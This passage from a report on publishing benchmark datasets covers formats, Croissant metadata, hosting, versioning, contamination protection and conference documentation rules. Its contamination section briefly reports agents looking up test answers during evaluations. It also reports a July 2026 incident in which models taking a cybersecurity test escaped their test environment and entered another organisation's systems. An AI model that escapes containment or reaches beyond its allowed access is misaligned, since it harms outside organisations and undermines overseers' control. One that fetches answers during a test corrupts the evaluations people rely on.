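CSV is the riskiest format for a benchmark because loading it can change the data without the user noticing. With its default settings, the Python library pandas turns the identifiers 001 and 002 into the numbers 1 and 2, and treats the answer "NA" as missing.

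JSON Lines suits a benchmark of a few thousand items, since anyone can open the file and see what changed between versions. Parquet is better for large datasets and preserves each column's data type. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) note in *Croissant* that the hosting platforms Hugging Face and OpenML convert most datasets to Parquet anyway. Authors can release both formats if a script generates one from the other, so that nobody corrects an error in only one of them.

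Repeating the passage in every record is convenient but wastes space. The passages in the invented test split total about 206,000 tokens, but 4.55 million if each of its 10,000 items includes a copy. Parquet compresses repeated text well, but in JSON Lines it may be better to put the passages in a second file and link the two files through passage_id.

### What conversion to one schema loses

If every author followed the same schema, users would need only one program to read all the datasets. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) came close to this in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* by converting 18 question-answering datasets to one format. They wanted to test how well systems cope with unfamiliar data, so ten teams trained systems on six of the datasets and the organisers scored those systems on the other twelve. The best system reached an average F1 of 72.5, 10.7 points above the organisers' baseline.

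The format had two main rules. Every answer had to be a stretch of text from the passage, and passages ended after 800 tokens. Answers of this kind are easy to score, and it is simpler to drop the options from a multiple-choice question than to invent good wrong options for a question without them. But the rules excluded a lot:

| Dataset | What the organisers kept | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
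| Natural Questions | Questions with a short answer, and the part of the page around it | Other questions, and the rest of the page |
| HotpotQA | The paragraphs needed for the answer | Irrelevant paragraphs that made the search harder |
| DROP | Answers that occur in the passage | Numbers that a system has to calculate |
| DuoRC | Questions with an answer | Questions marked as unanswerable |
| RACE | High-school questions whose right answer occurs in the passage | Wrong options and fill-in-the-blank questions |
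| TextbookQA | Questions about text | Questions with diagrams, and true-or-false questions |

Converting a dataset to a common format often changes what it tests, even though the dataset keeps its name. Passages in the converted Natural Questions average 153 tokens, while whole pages contain thousands. Most of the original DROP questions ask for a number, but the conversion removed the answers that require arithmetic.

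Conversion also added information that may be wrong. Many of the datasets didn't include answer positions, so Fisch and colleagues marked every place where the answer's text occurred. If the answer is "1912" and the passage mentions that year three times, all three mentions are marked, even if only one sentence supports the answer. These marks didn't affect the scores, which depended only on the answer's wording, but they could affect training because the baseline system learned from the first occurrence in each piece of text.

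The MRQA organisers also changed the splits. To get about 1,500 test questions per dataset, they used each original test split first and then, if necessary, took questions from the training and development splits. A question can therefore be a test item in MRQA and a training item in the original dataset. Users could find these cases if each record kept the question's original identifier and split name.

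### Keeping the original beside the common version

*BigBIO* (Weber, Altay and colleagues, 2022), a library of 126 biomedical datasets, avoids some of these losses. It offers each dataset in a *source view*, which stays as close as possible to the original, and a *harmonised view*, which uses one of six schemas for different kinds of task. The question-answering schema has fields for identifiers, the question and its type, the options, the context and a list of answers.

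Common schemas let Weber and colleagues train one model on 67 of the datasets with eight conversion scripts, one per type of task, instead of the 67 they might otherwise have needed. They could also run the same automatic tests on every dataset. These tests found answer or label positions that were off by one character, positions that ignored spaces, and one dataset with no positions.

The six schemas did not fit all the data. The question-answering schema had no proper place for the longer text that explains an answer in PubMedQA. Every label had to be text, so a similarity score of 3.5 became the string "3.5", and users had to know the dataset to turn it back into a number. Some tasks, such as labelling each word with its part of speech, fitted none of the schemas well. In these cases, the source view keeps the original information.

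Datasets that passed the tests could still contain conversion errors. Weber and colleagues found many more bugs when they used the datasets to train and test models, sometimes because a score was implausibly high or low. They also found labels that were technically valid but unhelpful, such as the code "CPR:6" for a drug that blocks another molecule's effect. A label in words would have made it easier to write a prompt.

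Lhoest, Villanova del Moral and colleagues (2021) standardised less in *Datasets*. Their Hugging Face library, which had more than 650 datasets at the time, loads each one with a single line of code as a table with typed columns. A small program converts each dataset but keeps its own fields, so the text that a system has to read is called "context" in SQuAD and "passage" in BoolQ, and users have to match the two themselves.

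### The case against one schema for every task

The main argument against a universal schema is that questions that don't fit it tend to be left out, as the DROP questions with calculated answers were. The remaining questions may be easier or simply different. Adding an optional field for every exception would keep all the questions, but the schema would soon have dozens of fields that are empty in most datasets.

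Newer benchmarks are harder to put into a consistent format. A coding task needs a repository, the exact version the agent starts from, an issue, a software environment and a set of tests. If all of these were put in one "context" field, a program could make little use of them.

A shared schema works best for a group of similar datasets. A new reading benchmark, for example, can reuse a well-known one's field names where the meaning is the same and add its own fields for the rest. For datasets that differ more, standardising the description of the data is more practical than standardising the data itself. A program can then use the description to find which column holds the question, whatever the column is called.

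### Croissant, part by part

A Croissant file accompanies the data and describes it in JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which terms can refer to shared vocabularies. Most of its general terms come from schema.org, the vocabulary that search engines read on web pages. Akhtar and colleagues divide the format into four layers: facts about the dataset, its files, the structure of its records, and meanings specific to machine learning.

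The excerpts below describe the invented test split under the name ExampleQA. They leave out the opening list of vocabularies and other entries that take web addresses. The first excerpt covers the dataset and its file:

```json
"name": "ExampleQA",
"description": "10,000 four-option questions on 500 passages.",
"creator": {"@type": "sc:Person", "name": "A. Researcher"},
"datePublished": "2026-12-01",
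"version": "1.0.0",
"distribution": [{
  "@type": "cr:FileObject",
  "@id": "items-file",
  "contentUrl": "items.parquet",
  "encodingFormat": "application/x-parquet",
  "sha256": "4be1...c09a"
}]
```

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every Croissant file to state the dataset's name, description, licence, web page, creators, publication date and files, as well as the version of Croissant it follows. It recommends a version number for the dataset but doesn't require one, and it doesn't require any counts. The long code after "sha256" is a checksum, which changes if anyone alters the file. If a benchmark has thousands of files, for example in a separate folder for each coding task, a *FileSet* can describe them all with one pattern.

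Next comes the structure. A *RecordSet* is a set of similar records, and a *Field* is one piece of information in each record, usually a column:

```json
"recordSet": [{
  "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
  "@id": "items",
  "key": {"@id": "items/item_id"},
  "field": [
    {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "items/item_id",
     "dataType": "sc:Text",
     "source": {"fileObject": {"@id": "items-file"},
                "extract": {"column": "item_id"}}},
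    {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "items/answers",
     "dataType": ["sc:Text", "cr:Label"], "isArray": true,
     "source": {"fileObject": {"@id": "items-file"},
                "extract": {"column": "answers"}}},
    {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "items/split",
     "dataType": "sc:Text",
     "references": {"@id": "splits/name"},
     "source": {"fileObject": {"@id": "items-file"},
                "extract": {"column": "split"}}}
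  ]
}]
```

The "key" line specifies that each item_id occurs only once. Each "source" specifies which column of which file a program should read. The fields for the passage, question and options would look like the one for item_id. If the passages were in a second file, passage_id could refer to it just as "items/split" refers to the list of splits.

Two entries in this excerpt carry machine-learning meanings. The type "cr:Label" marks the answers as what a system should predict, so a careful program can keep them out of the prompt. The split field points to a second record set, which gives the splits a standard meaning:

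```json
{"@type": "cr:RecordSet", "@id": "splits",
 "dataType": "cr:Split",
 "key": {"@id": "splits/name"},
 "field": [
   {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "splits/name", "dataType": "sc:Text"},
   {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "splits/url", "dataType": "cr:Split"}],
 "data": [{"splits/name": "test", "splits/url": "cr:TestSplit"}]}
```

The term "cr:TestSplit" would identify the test split even if it were named "final" or "eval". MLCommons describes these machine-learning features as experimental, so the terms may change.

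It is hard to judge from published evidence how easy this is for newcomers. In a study by Akhtar and colleagues, nine participants described ten well-known datasets and found the Croissant format readable and complete, but all of them came from the community that develops it.

### Adding statistics

Version 1.1, published on 29 January 2026, shows how to put statistics into the same file as *annotations*, which are fields attached to a record set or to another field. The number of items belongs to the whole record set:

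```json
"annotation": [{
  "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "items/count",
  "value": 10000, "dataType": "wd:Q4049983"
}]
```

The code at the end identifies an entry in the public database Wikidata for "cardinality", the number of elements in a set. A program can therefore recognise the figure as a count without understanding the name "items/count".

Mean question length is more difficult. The specification's own example attaches a mean of 42.51 to a field with people's ages, where it is obvious what the average covers. A question is text, and a mean of 13 attached to it could refer to characters, words or tokens. One solution is to add a column with the token count of each question and attach the mean to that:

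```json
{"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "items/question_tokens",
 "dataType": "sc:Integer",
 "source": {"fileObject": {"@id": "items-file"},
            "extract": {"column": "question_tokens"}},
 "annotation": [
   {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "items/question_tokens/mean",
    "value": 13, "dataType": "ddi-stats:7975ed0"},
   {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "items/question_tokens/tokenizer",
    "value": "o200k_base (tiktoken 0.12.0), no special tokens",
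    "dataType": "sc:Text"}]}
```

The only standard part is the code "ddi-stats:7975ed0", which means "arithmetic mean" in a vocabulary for social-science data. Croissant has no term for a token count or for the tokenizer that produced it, and "question_tokens" is a private name that another benchmark's authors would probably not choose. A program that collected a thousand Croissant files could therefore find all the means but couldn't tell which ones were comparable.

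Authors may use terms from other vocabularies, but the specification leaves whoever reads the file to interpret them. Until the community agrees on a term, the best option is to state the tokenizer in its own annotation, as here, and repeat it in the paper. Either way, readers can use the extra column to calculate the median and the 95th percentile.

### Naming a source does not measure overlap

MLCommons (2026) lists provenance, a record of where data came from, among the main additions in version 1.1. Croissant takes its provenance terms from PROV-O, a standard of the web consortium W3C. If ExampleQA had taken questions from Natural Questions, its authors could add one line:

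```json
"prov:wasDerivedFrom": {"@id": "urn:dataset:NaturalQuestions"}
```

The line would be the same whether they had taken ten questions or all 10,000, and whether they had taken questions, passages or both. It also wouldn't reveal overlap between datasets with a common source. Every Wikipedia-based dataset in the survey by Dzendzik and colleagues could have a line correctly naming Wikipedia as its source, and readers still wouldn't know which of the datasets share articles.

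The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that helped write version 1.1, says the new terms enable a complete chain of custody. That seems optimistic, because the chain contains only what authors know and write down.

Authors can document deliberate reuse by recording provenance for each item. They add a column with the identifier of the original question, attach it to the question field as an annotation, and map it to "prov:wasDerivedFrom". Counting the filled cells for each source then gives the number of items deliberately taken from it. Finding unknown copies still requires the search described in the previous section. Croissant has no standard term for the search result, so it belongs in the "overlaps" column and in the paper's overlap table.

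### How the metadata gets made

Few people write such files by hand. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate Croissant metadata from the files that users upload, and the Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with such metadata on Hugging Face alone. Open-data portals that use the CKAN software can do something similar with a plugin. According to CKAN, the plugin exposes column names and types for data imported into CKAN's database.

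Automatically generated metadata can be incomplete or wrong. In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) uploaded seven datasets, mostly medical, to Hugging Face and Kaggle. Hugging Face's metadata had no record sets for five of them. For another, it treated five separate tables as a single training split and listed 25 fields instead of 83. Kaggle labelled identification numbers as text and columns that store minutes since a patient's admission as dates.

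A text benchmark is simpler than hospital records, so its authors can probably expect fewer errors. They should still check for merged tables if they release items and passages as two files.

Al Attrach and colleagues built Croissant Baker, a program that generates the metadata on the author's own computer. It suits data that people may not upload, such as patient records or a private test set. It reads column types directly from Parquet files and infers them from the contents of CSV and JSON Lines files. The table shows how often its types agreed with a reference:

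| Reference | Fields compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata submitted with 25 datasets at NeurIPS 2025 | 235 | 97.9% |
| Metadata written by the producers of 55 genetics datasets | 819 | 97.4% |
| Official definitions for a set of health records | 406 | 97.8% |

The first figure is probably the weakest evidence. All 25 datasets came from Hugging Face, so a program that read the same files may have generated much of the reference metadata. The figure also covers only fields that appear in both versions. The genetics datasets are a better test, and Croissant Baker recovered every field name in them. In all 21 disagreements, the producers had given a decimal type to a column of whole numbers, so Croissant Baker was arguably right.

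These percentages measure the identification of column types, such as whole numbers or text, which is the easy part of describing a benchmark. Croissant Baker doesn't work out links between tables. Authors have to supply the description, licence and creators, and will probably also need to add the splits and labels. The program checks only a sample of the rows, so it can misidentify the type of a column with irregular contents. It also skips formats it doesn't support, which is why it produced no metadata for one of the NeurIPS datasets.

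In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) studied the facts that a program can't infer from data files. They had language models read dataset papers and fill in 30 Croissant fields, 10 for basic facts such as the licence and 20 for topics such as data collection and known limitations. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers checked and corrected drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the reference answers. Arda and colleagues then scored other systems on 88 of these papers.

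The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer models may do better, since the test included none later than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The score is somewhat uncertain because a language model graded the longer answers. On 200 answers that people also graded, its grades differed from theirs 57 times and were more lenient in 45 of those cases.

The volunteers found fault with the first draft in 16.6% of their ratings. Of those ratings, 43.0% were for incomplete answers, 19.5% for information in the wrong field, and only 9.7% (about 1.6% of all ratings) for information the paper didn't contain. Sometimes the field itself was unclear, and the volunteers could not agree whether a dataset's "publisher" was the website that hosts it, the conference or the authors' institution.

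Dividing the work among several steps or agents made the results worse. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the whole paper in one go, it left 2.4% of the documented answers in the 20 longer fields empty, compared with 10.9% to 14.8% in the four more elaborate set-ups. A single request with the full paper is cheaper and more accurate for authors who want a first draft, which they are well placed to correct.

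Neither tool calculates text lengths, vocabulary or overlap, so authors have to compute those figures with their own scripts. Before release, someone should load the data through the finished Croissant file on a different computer, recount the items and compare the result with the paper. When Al Attrach and colleagues deliberately removed a file or renamed a column, the standard validation software detected the change, but it can't detect that a file with the right columns contains the wrong 10,000 questions.

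## Hosting, programmatic access and versions

A reader with only a download link has to fetch the whole dataset, work out its file format and write a script before checking a single figure. With an API, a program can request just the part it needs. Hugging Face provides one through its *dataset viewer*. These are the most useful requests for checking a benchmark, from Hugging Face's *Quickstart*:

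| Request | What it returns |
|---|---|
| /splits | The names of the subsets and splits |
| /size | Rows, columns and bytes for each split |
| /rows | Up to 100 rows, starting anywhere in a split |
| /search | The rows that contain a given text |
| /parquet | The location and size of each Parquet file |
| /statistics | Counts, lengths and label frequencies for each column |

For Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review sentences, a /size request returns row counts of 8,530 for training, 1,066 for validation and 1,066 for test, so a reader can check a paper's item counts in a few seconds. Reading the whole dataset through /rows would take 108 requests, so it's better to use /parquet, which lists one file per split.

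### The response for CoLA

CoLA is part of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. It contains English sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. Hugging Face's *Explore statistics over split data* prints the full /statistics response for its training split, which has 8,551 sentences:

| Column | Treated as | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| idx | Whole number | Minimum 0, mean 4,275, maximum 8,550 |
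| label | Category | 6,023 acceptable, 2,528 unacceptable |
| sentence | Text | Minimum 6, median 37, mean 40.7, standard deviation 19.1, maximum 231 |

The first row is useless because "idx" is only a row number. The second shows that always answering "acceptable" would score 70.4% on this split. The third gives sentence lengths in characters, so readers can't compare them directly with a paper's token counts.

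The response includes a histogram with ten ranges of about equal width, but no 95th percentile. The first three ranges, up to 75 characters, contain 94.0% of the sentences, and the first four, up to 98 characters, contain 98.4%, so the 95th percentile is between 75 and 98 characters.

Ten ranges are too few if one text is much longer than the rest. In the earlier example of nine passages with 80 to 150 tokens and one with 4,000, the nine short passages would all fall into the first range.

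The viewer doesn't report text lengths for some columns. It treats a text column as a category if at most 20% of its values are distinct and it has fewer than 1,000 distinct values. The invented test split repeats 500 passages across 10,000 rows, so its passage column would meet both conditions. The response would then show how many questions each passage has, but not how long the passages are. If the answers are in a list, the viewer counts the answers in each list but doesn't measure their length. Authors can avoid both problems by storing lengths as whole numbers in separate columns, such as the "input_chars" and "question_tokens" columns suggested in the previous section.

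For datasets above 5 GB, the figures, including the number of examples, cover only the first 5 GB, and a field called "partial" is set to true. A reader who overlooks this field will report too few examples.

### Choosing a host

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, prefers four hosts for new datasets. All four generate Croissant metadata and let programs download the data. The storage limits and the rules for reviewers in this table come from the 2026 guidelines of NeurIPS:

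| Host | Storage limit | Access for reviewers before publication | Permanent identifier | Loading from Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Dataverse | 1 TB per dataset, 2.5 GB per file | Private link | DOI | Client library |
| Kaggle | 200 GB per dataset | Private link | DOI | Client library or Croissant loader |
| Hugging Face | 300 GB per public dataset | Dataset must be public | DOI | Datasets library |
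| OpenML | 200 GB per dataset | Dataset must be public | OpenML's own number | Client library |

A DOI is a permanent code that leads to a dataset's current address, if the host keeps that address up to date. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues note in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) that many machine-learning datasets have no DOI and are available only from GitHub or a research group's website.

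Storage limits rarely matter for text. The invented test split, with about 5.5 million tokens, would take up roughly 25 MB. The figure for Hugging Face also seems out of date, because its *Storage limits* page now sets no limit per dataset and counts uploads against the account's total. Under the current plans, free accounts usually get up to 5 TB of public storage for work with enough impact, but only 100 GB of private storage.

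The choice of host is more likely to depend on access during peer review. A private link keeps the data out of public view but may reveal who the authors are. ASU Library's *Private URLs for unpublished datasets* warns that links on its own repository show names and affiliations, which would defeat anonymous review. If a host requires datasets to be public, authors can use an anonymous account.

Self-hosting makes sense when the data can't leave an institution, for example because of patient consent or a publisher's licence. NeurIPS treats institutional hosting as a special case when access is gated for ethical reasons. It also accepts other custom hosting, but since 2025 it has required that hosting to ensure long-term access and include a Croissant description. For an ordinary text benchmark, an established host is safer because someone has to pay for a self-hosted server and repair it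 after the project ends. NeurIPS doesn't require dataset hosting if the contribution is software that agents work in rather than a fixed set of data.

### How access is lost

The simplest failure is a dead link, which can happen when a research group redesigns its website or a student's account closes after graduation. ASU Library reminds authors that even a DOI printed in a paper leads nowhere until they publish the dataset.

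Sometimes the software changes even though the data stay where they are. The conversion scripts in Hugging Face's Datasets library could run any code on the user's computer. A staff reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* explains that Hugging Face first turned off the viewer for datasets with these scripts because some people were abusing it. In 2025, version 4.0.0 of the library stopped running the scripts.

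This broke several well-known benchmarks for anyone who upgraded. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a set of questions that require web search, no longer loaded. The maintainer replied that she had no time to fix it, and another user then converted the data to Parquet. For CoNLL-2003, a benchmark for finding names in news text, the advice in *Cannot load Conll2003* was to load a copy from a different account or go back to an older version of the library.

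Both fixes have drawbacks. A copy has a different name, and users have to trust that its contents are the same. An old library version may stop working with the other software a project needs. By November 2026, the current release was Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026). Datasets released as plain JSON Lines or Parquet files didn't have this problem.

A whole service can also close, as Papers with Code did in July 2025. This popular website linked papers to their code and collected benchmark results. It referred readers to datasets but did not store them (Park and Jeoung, 2022, *Raison d’être of the benchmark dataset*), so its closure did not delete the data. The closure did remove many leaderboards and links, some of them permanently (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026, *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*).

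Volunteers saved much of the material from Papers with Code, and Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has about 300,000 rows of links between papers and code. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes how a Hugging Face engineer launched a new site under the old name in May 2026. But a benchmark paper that had relied on the original leaderboard to record its results would have depended on other people to save them.

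López-Moreno and colleagues note that Papers with Code joined Facebook AI in 2019, promising to remain "neutral, open and free". Hugging Face is also about to change owners. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that it will remain an open platform. The deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). There is no particular reason to expect datasets to disappear, but keeping a second copy elsewhere costs almost nothing.

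### Versions and checksums

A dataset can also change without anyone noticing. Longjohn and colleagues show three versions of Iris, a classic set of flower measurements. One has wrong values for the 35th and 38th flowers, and another gives the 90th flower a petal length of 5 instead of 4. All three look normal when loaded. Because researchers used different versions for years, published results on Iris may not be comparable.

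Five habits prevent most of these problems:

- *Version numbers.* Every change to a data file gets a new number, and old versions stay available.
- *Checksums.* The paper or the Croissant file lists a SHA-256 code for each file, which a reader can compare with the code of the downloaded copy.
- *A change log.* It states what changed, when and why, with the identifiers of the affected items.
- *An archived copy.* A second host stores the same files, preferably under a DOI.
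- *The version beside every score.* "91.0% on ExampleQA 1.0.0" is a result that someone else can check.

For the invented benchmark, a change log could look like this. The last column shows the same answers from Model A, scored again each time:

| Version | Date | Change | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 1 December 2026 | First release, 10,000 test items | 91.0% |
| 1.0.1 | 15 January 2027 | Corrected the licence in the metadata, data unchanged | 91.0% |
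| 2.0.0 | 2 March 2027 | Corrected 40 reference answers | 91.3% |
| 3.0.0 | 10 June 2027 | Withdrew 60 ambiguous questions | 91.6% |

Model A gained 0.6 points without any change to the model. If Model B had scored 91.4% on version 1.0.0, a table without version numbers would rank it below Model A, even though it beat Model A on that version. In this log, the first part of the version number changes whenever a correction can affect scores, so readers can see which results they can compare.

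Files can contain the same rows but have different checksums. For example, the original Rotten Tomatoes files take up 487,770 bytes, while the viewer's Parquet versions of the same rows take up 881,052. A paper should therefore state which files its checksums are for. Authors should also avoid releasing a dataset in Hugging Face's Buckets, because Hugging Face designed them for files that change constantly and does not keep old versions.

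If authors withdraw a dataset, its page should stay online with the reason for the withdrawal. Longjohn and colleagues cite a study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which came without a reason. Researchers sometimes keep using withdrawn datasets, and a notice at the old address is the most likely way to reach them.

### Open access and a clean test

The same requests that make a benchmark easy to check can put its test items on the web in plain text, where a program that collects training data may find them. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, recommend assuming that any test data a crawler can reach will end up in a training set. Authors can protect a test set in several ways:

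| Method | What it helps prevent | Cost for people who check the data | Cost for reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker (canary) string | Training by developers who filter for it | None | None |
| Encrypted file with a published password | Automatic collection | One extra step, and no viewer statistics | Low, unless the licence forbids changes |
| Gated access | Automatic collection and anonymous downloads | An account, and sometimes a wait for approval | Programs need an access token |
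| Public questions, hidden answers | Copying of the reference answers | Outsiders can't check the answers | Every score needs the authors' server |
| Private questions and answers | Copying of the items | Outsiders can't check anything | The authors have to run every system |

Encryption takes the least effort of the methods that don't depend on developers searching for a marker. Jacovi and colleagues suggest putting the test split in a password-protected zip file and publishing the password next to it. The password can be public because the aim is only to stop crawlers. Ordinary compression is not enough, since some crawlers unpack files automatically.

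Jacovi and colleagues also recommend a "no derivatives" licence, so that nobody republishes the items in plain text, but such a licence may also prevent people from sharing translations, corrected versions or conversions to a common format. Their paper mentions an alternative that seems better for most benchmarks, a licence that allows changes but requires anyone who shares the data to keep it encrypted.

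With gated access, users must log in and accept conditions before they can download a dataset. Scripts can still use gated datasets on Hugging Face, but their API requests must include an access token. Gating does not stop an approved user from posting the files elsewhere.

Hidden answers offer stronger protection, but someone has to maintain a scoring server for years. Researchers may also avoid the server. Jacovi and colleagues picked five datasets with leaderboards at random. For each dataset, they found an average of 4.2 models whose developers cited the data but reported development-set results instead of submitting to the leaderboard. If the answers need human grading, the host may have to pay for every submission.

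The server can also leak answers. If it reports exact scores, a developer can submit two files that differ in one answer and see which file scores higher. Limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores make this much slower.

### Private sets still reach the model

Testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to its provider. If a language model grades the answers, the grader's provider receives the reference answers too. Jacovi and colleagues therefore advise authors not to test models through an API unless the company offers a way to keep the data out of training. Authors should check the current terms for both the tested model and the grader, and record them with the date.

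For some tasks, using a new version of each question can limit the damage. Jacovi and colleagues describe turning questions into templates whose numbers or names a program can change. All systems in one round get the same variant, which is then published. This suits arithmetic better than questions about a fixed passage, and someone has to check that every variant has a correct answer.

The 2023 advice does not cover agents that look up answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues note that this can happen even if the benchmark appeared after the model's training ended. A published password would hardly stop an agent that can search the web and run code, so whoever runs the test has to block access to the files or cut the network connection. Even isolation can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment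 and got into another organisation's systems.

Secrecy also doesn't help when the answer has become public in another way. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a question in which a model must predict which gene causes a disease. If researchers have identified the gene since the question was written and the model's training data include the discovery, the model can recall the answer instead of predicting it.

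A reasonable compromise for many benchmarks is to publish most of the test items in an encrypted file and keep a smaller set private. NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* also describes public validation and test sets collected in the same way as a private one. If a model does much better on the public items than on the private ones, it may have been trained on them. With 10,000 public and 500 private items, independent of each other, and scores around 80%, a gap of more than about 3.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

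### Figures for a hidden test set

A dataset paper should report statistics even for items that are kept hidden. The SQuAD paper, for example, could have used one script to compute statistics for every split and presented them side by side, which would have filled the gap in the survey by Dzendzik and colleagues.

For a test set of a few thousand items, they can safely publish:

- the numbers of items, passages and source documents, including duplicates;
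- the text lengths, in characters and in tokens;
- the vocabulary size and the table of question words;
- the frequency of each label or answer position;
- the number of items that overlap with the public splits and with other datasets;
- a checksum of the hidden file.

Readers need label frequencies to judge a score. The frequencies also tell developers which answer to guess, but withholding them would not prevent this if there is a scoring server, because anyone can find the share of "yes" answers by submitting "yes" for every question.

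Authors should not publish the full word list, because rare names could reveal which documents they used. If a category has only one question, its average answer length also reveals the length of that answer. Combining groups with fewer than about ten items avoids this.

A checksum lets the authors show later that they did not change the test set, but it can reveal the contents of a very small file. A file with 20 yes/no answers has only about a million possible versions, and a laptop can compute the checksum of each in seconds to find the one that matches. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the checksum prevents this, if the authors keep the string secret for as long as the answers.

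Outsiders can check these figures only indirectly, by running the authors' script on the public splits. For a direct check, the authors can ask someone independent, such as a reviewer or the leaderboard's host, to run the script on the hidden files.

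## Whether authors comply and whether requirements help

Authors mostly decide for themselves whether to publish the figures described so far, because the main conferences ask for only a few of them.

ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that EMNLP and other language-processing conferences share, has authors fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. They state in item B6 whether they reported "relevant statistics like the number of examples" and details of the splits. Authors should give these counts even for well-known benchmarks.

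NeurIPS requires a Croissant file for its 2026 Evaluations and Datasets track. The file must include the core fields, such as name and licence, and "responsible AI" fields on topics such as limitations, biases, intended uses and source datasets.

The table compares both sets of rules with the list by Dzendzik and colleagues, plus computing needs. The last column covers Hugging Face's optional template for dataset cards, the pages that describe datasets on its site. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) sets out the template's sections.

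| Recommended fact | ACL Rolling Review checklist | NeurIPS 2026 dataset rules | Hugging Face card template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and splits | Number of examples, details of splits | No required count | Size, and how the authors split the data |
| Text lengths | Not named | Not named | Average length |
| Vocabulary size | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Question words | Not named | Not named | Not named |
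| Overlap with other data | Not named | Names of source datasets | Origin of the source data |
| Consistent format | Not named | Valid Croissant file | List of fields and an example record |
| Human score | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Reason for the dataset | Not named | Claims that the dataset supports | Motivation for creating it |
| Computing needs | Total budget for the paper's experiments | Not named | Not named |

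Neither conference system mentions text length, vocabulary, question words or measured overlap. Authors could report all four under "relevant statistics" in item B6, but they can also truthfully answer "yes" after giving a single count. Item C4 of the same checklist is useful here because it calls for the version and settings of any software package, which would include the tokenizer if authors report lengths.

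*BetterBench* includes two more of the recommended facts, human performance and the difference from related benchmarks, among its criteria, but no conference enforces those criteria.

### How NeurIPS tightened its rules

In 2024, NeurIPS encouraged authors to submit a Croissant metadata file. Many found this burdensome because the software was still at an early stage. By 2025 the preferred dataset hosts could generate the file, and the track's chairs made it compulsory. They wanted to give reviewers a common standard for assessing datasets and to have software check the metadata.

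In December 2025, NeurIPS reported on the first year of the requirement. The track had received 1,995 submissions. Licence information was missing in 11.9% of cases, a description in 4.9% and a web address in 3.5%. The responsible-AI fields were still optional, and few authors filled them in.

Automation may explain as much of this contrast as the requirement does, even though both groups of fields belong in the same file. More than 80% of the accepted papers used one of the hosts that fill in the core fields automatically, while authors have to write the responsible-AI fields themselves.

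After the decisions, NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers. Of the 851 authors who answered, 82% said hosting had gone smoothly and 16% reported difficulties. The usual causes were datasets of a terabyte or more, limits on requests to the hosts, and unstable websites just before the deadline. Automatic Croissant files also failed for some complex datasets. Still, 58% of the authors thought the new rules had made reviews fairer or more thorough.

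The reviewers' answers are weaker evidence, because only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded. Of these, 69% found the automated metadata reports useful, but 11% had judged the dataset from the paper alone.

In 2026 the responsible-AI fields became compulsory too, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced. The possible penalties now depend on the problem:

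| Problem | Possible consequence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Invalid Croissant file, or data that reviewers can't access | Rejection without review |
| Missing responsible-AI fields | A flag during review, and possibly rejection |
| Empty or placeholder text | A report to the area chair, and possibly rejection without review |
| Small format error or unclear text | Correction when the authors reply to the reviews |
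| Data not public by the deadline for the final version | Removal from the conference and its proceedings |

NeurIPS says in its reviewer guidelines that it checked submissions after the deadline and rejected those that clearly lacked a valid file. It also gives reviewers an automated report on whether each dataset's links work and its required fields are present. Reviewers still have to judge whether the text in those fields is adequate.

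NeurIPS (2026) requires less of some submissions. It exempts audits that only reuse public data, and authors may leave out the description of the records if Croissant can't handle the file type. For datasets above 4 GB, it also asks for a small sample that reviewers can inspect.

### What authors say about their own papers

The largest study of compliance, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), analysed 10,405 responses that authors gave about their own papers. They were answering an earlier checklist from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item, but they could submit a paper whatever they answered.

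About 44% of the submissions presented new data. These are the "yes" rates among them:

| Checklist item | Submissions with new data that answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Relevant statistics, such as number of examples | 97.3% |
| Details of the splits | 91.7% |
| Excluded data and preprocessing steps | 91.4% |
| Names of the languages | 86.6% |
| Description of how the authors collected the data | 86.0% |

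The 97.3% doesn't show how many papers gave text lengths or vocabulary because, as with item B6, authors could honestly answer "yes" if they reported just one count. Of the submissions with new data, 28.9% offered no download, so outsiders could not compute the missing figures for them.

Self-reports probably overstate compliance. Authors can tick "yes" throughout to finish the form quickly, and 664 submissions (6.4%) had "yes" for every item. At each of the four conferences, the acceptance rate for these papers was 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of the answers did not match the papers. They also cite a check at NeurIPS 2019, where authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7% of all submissions.

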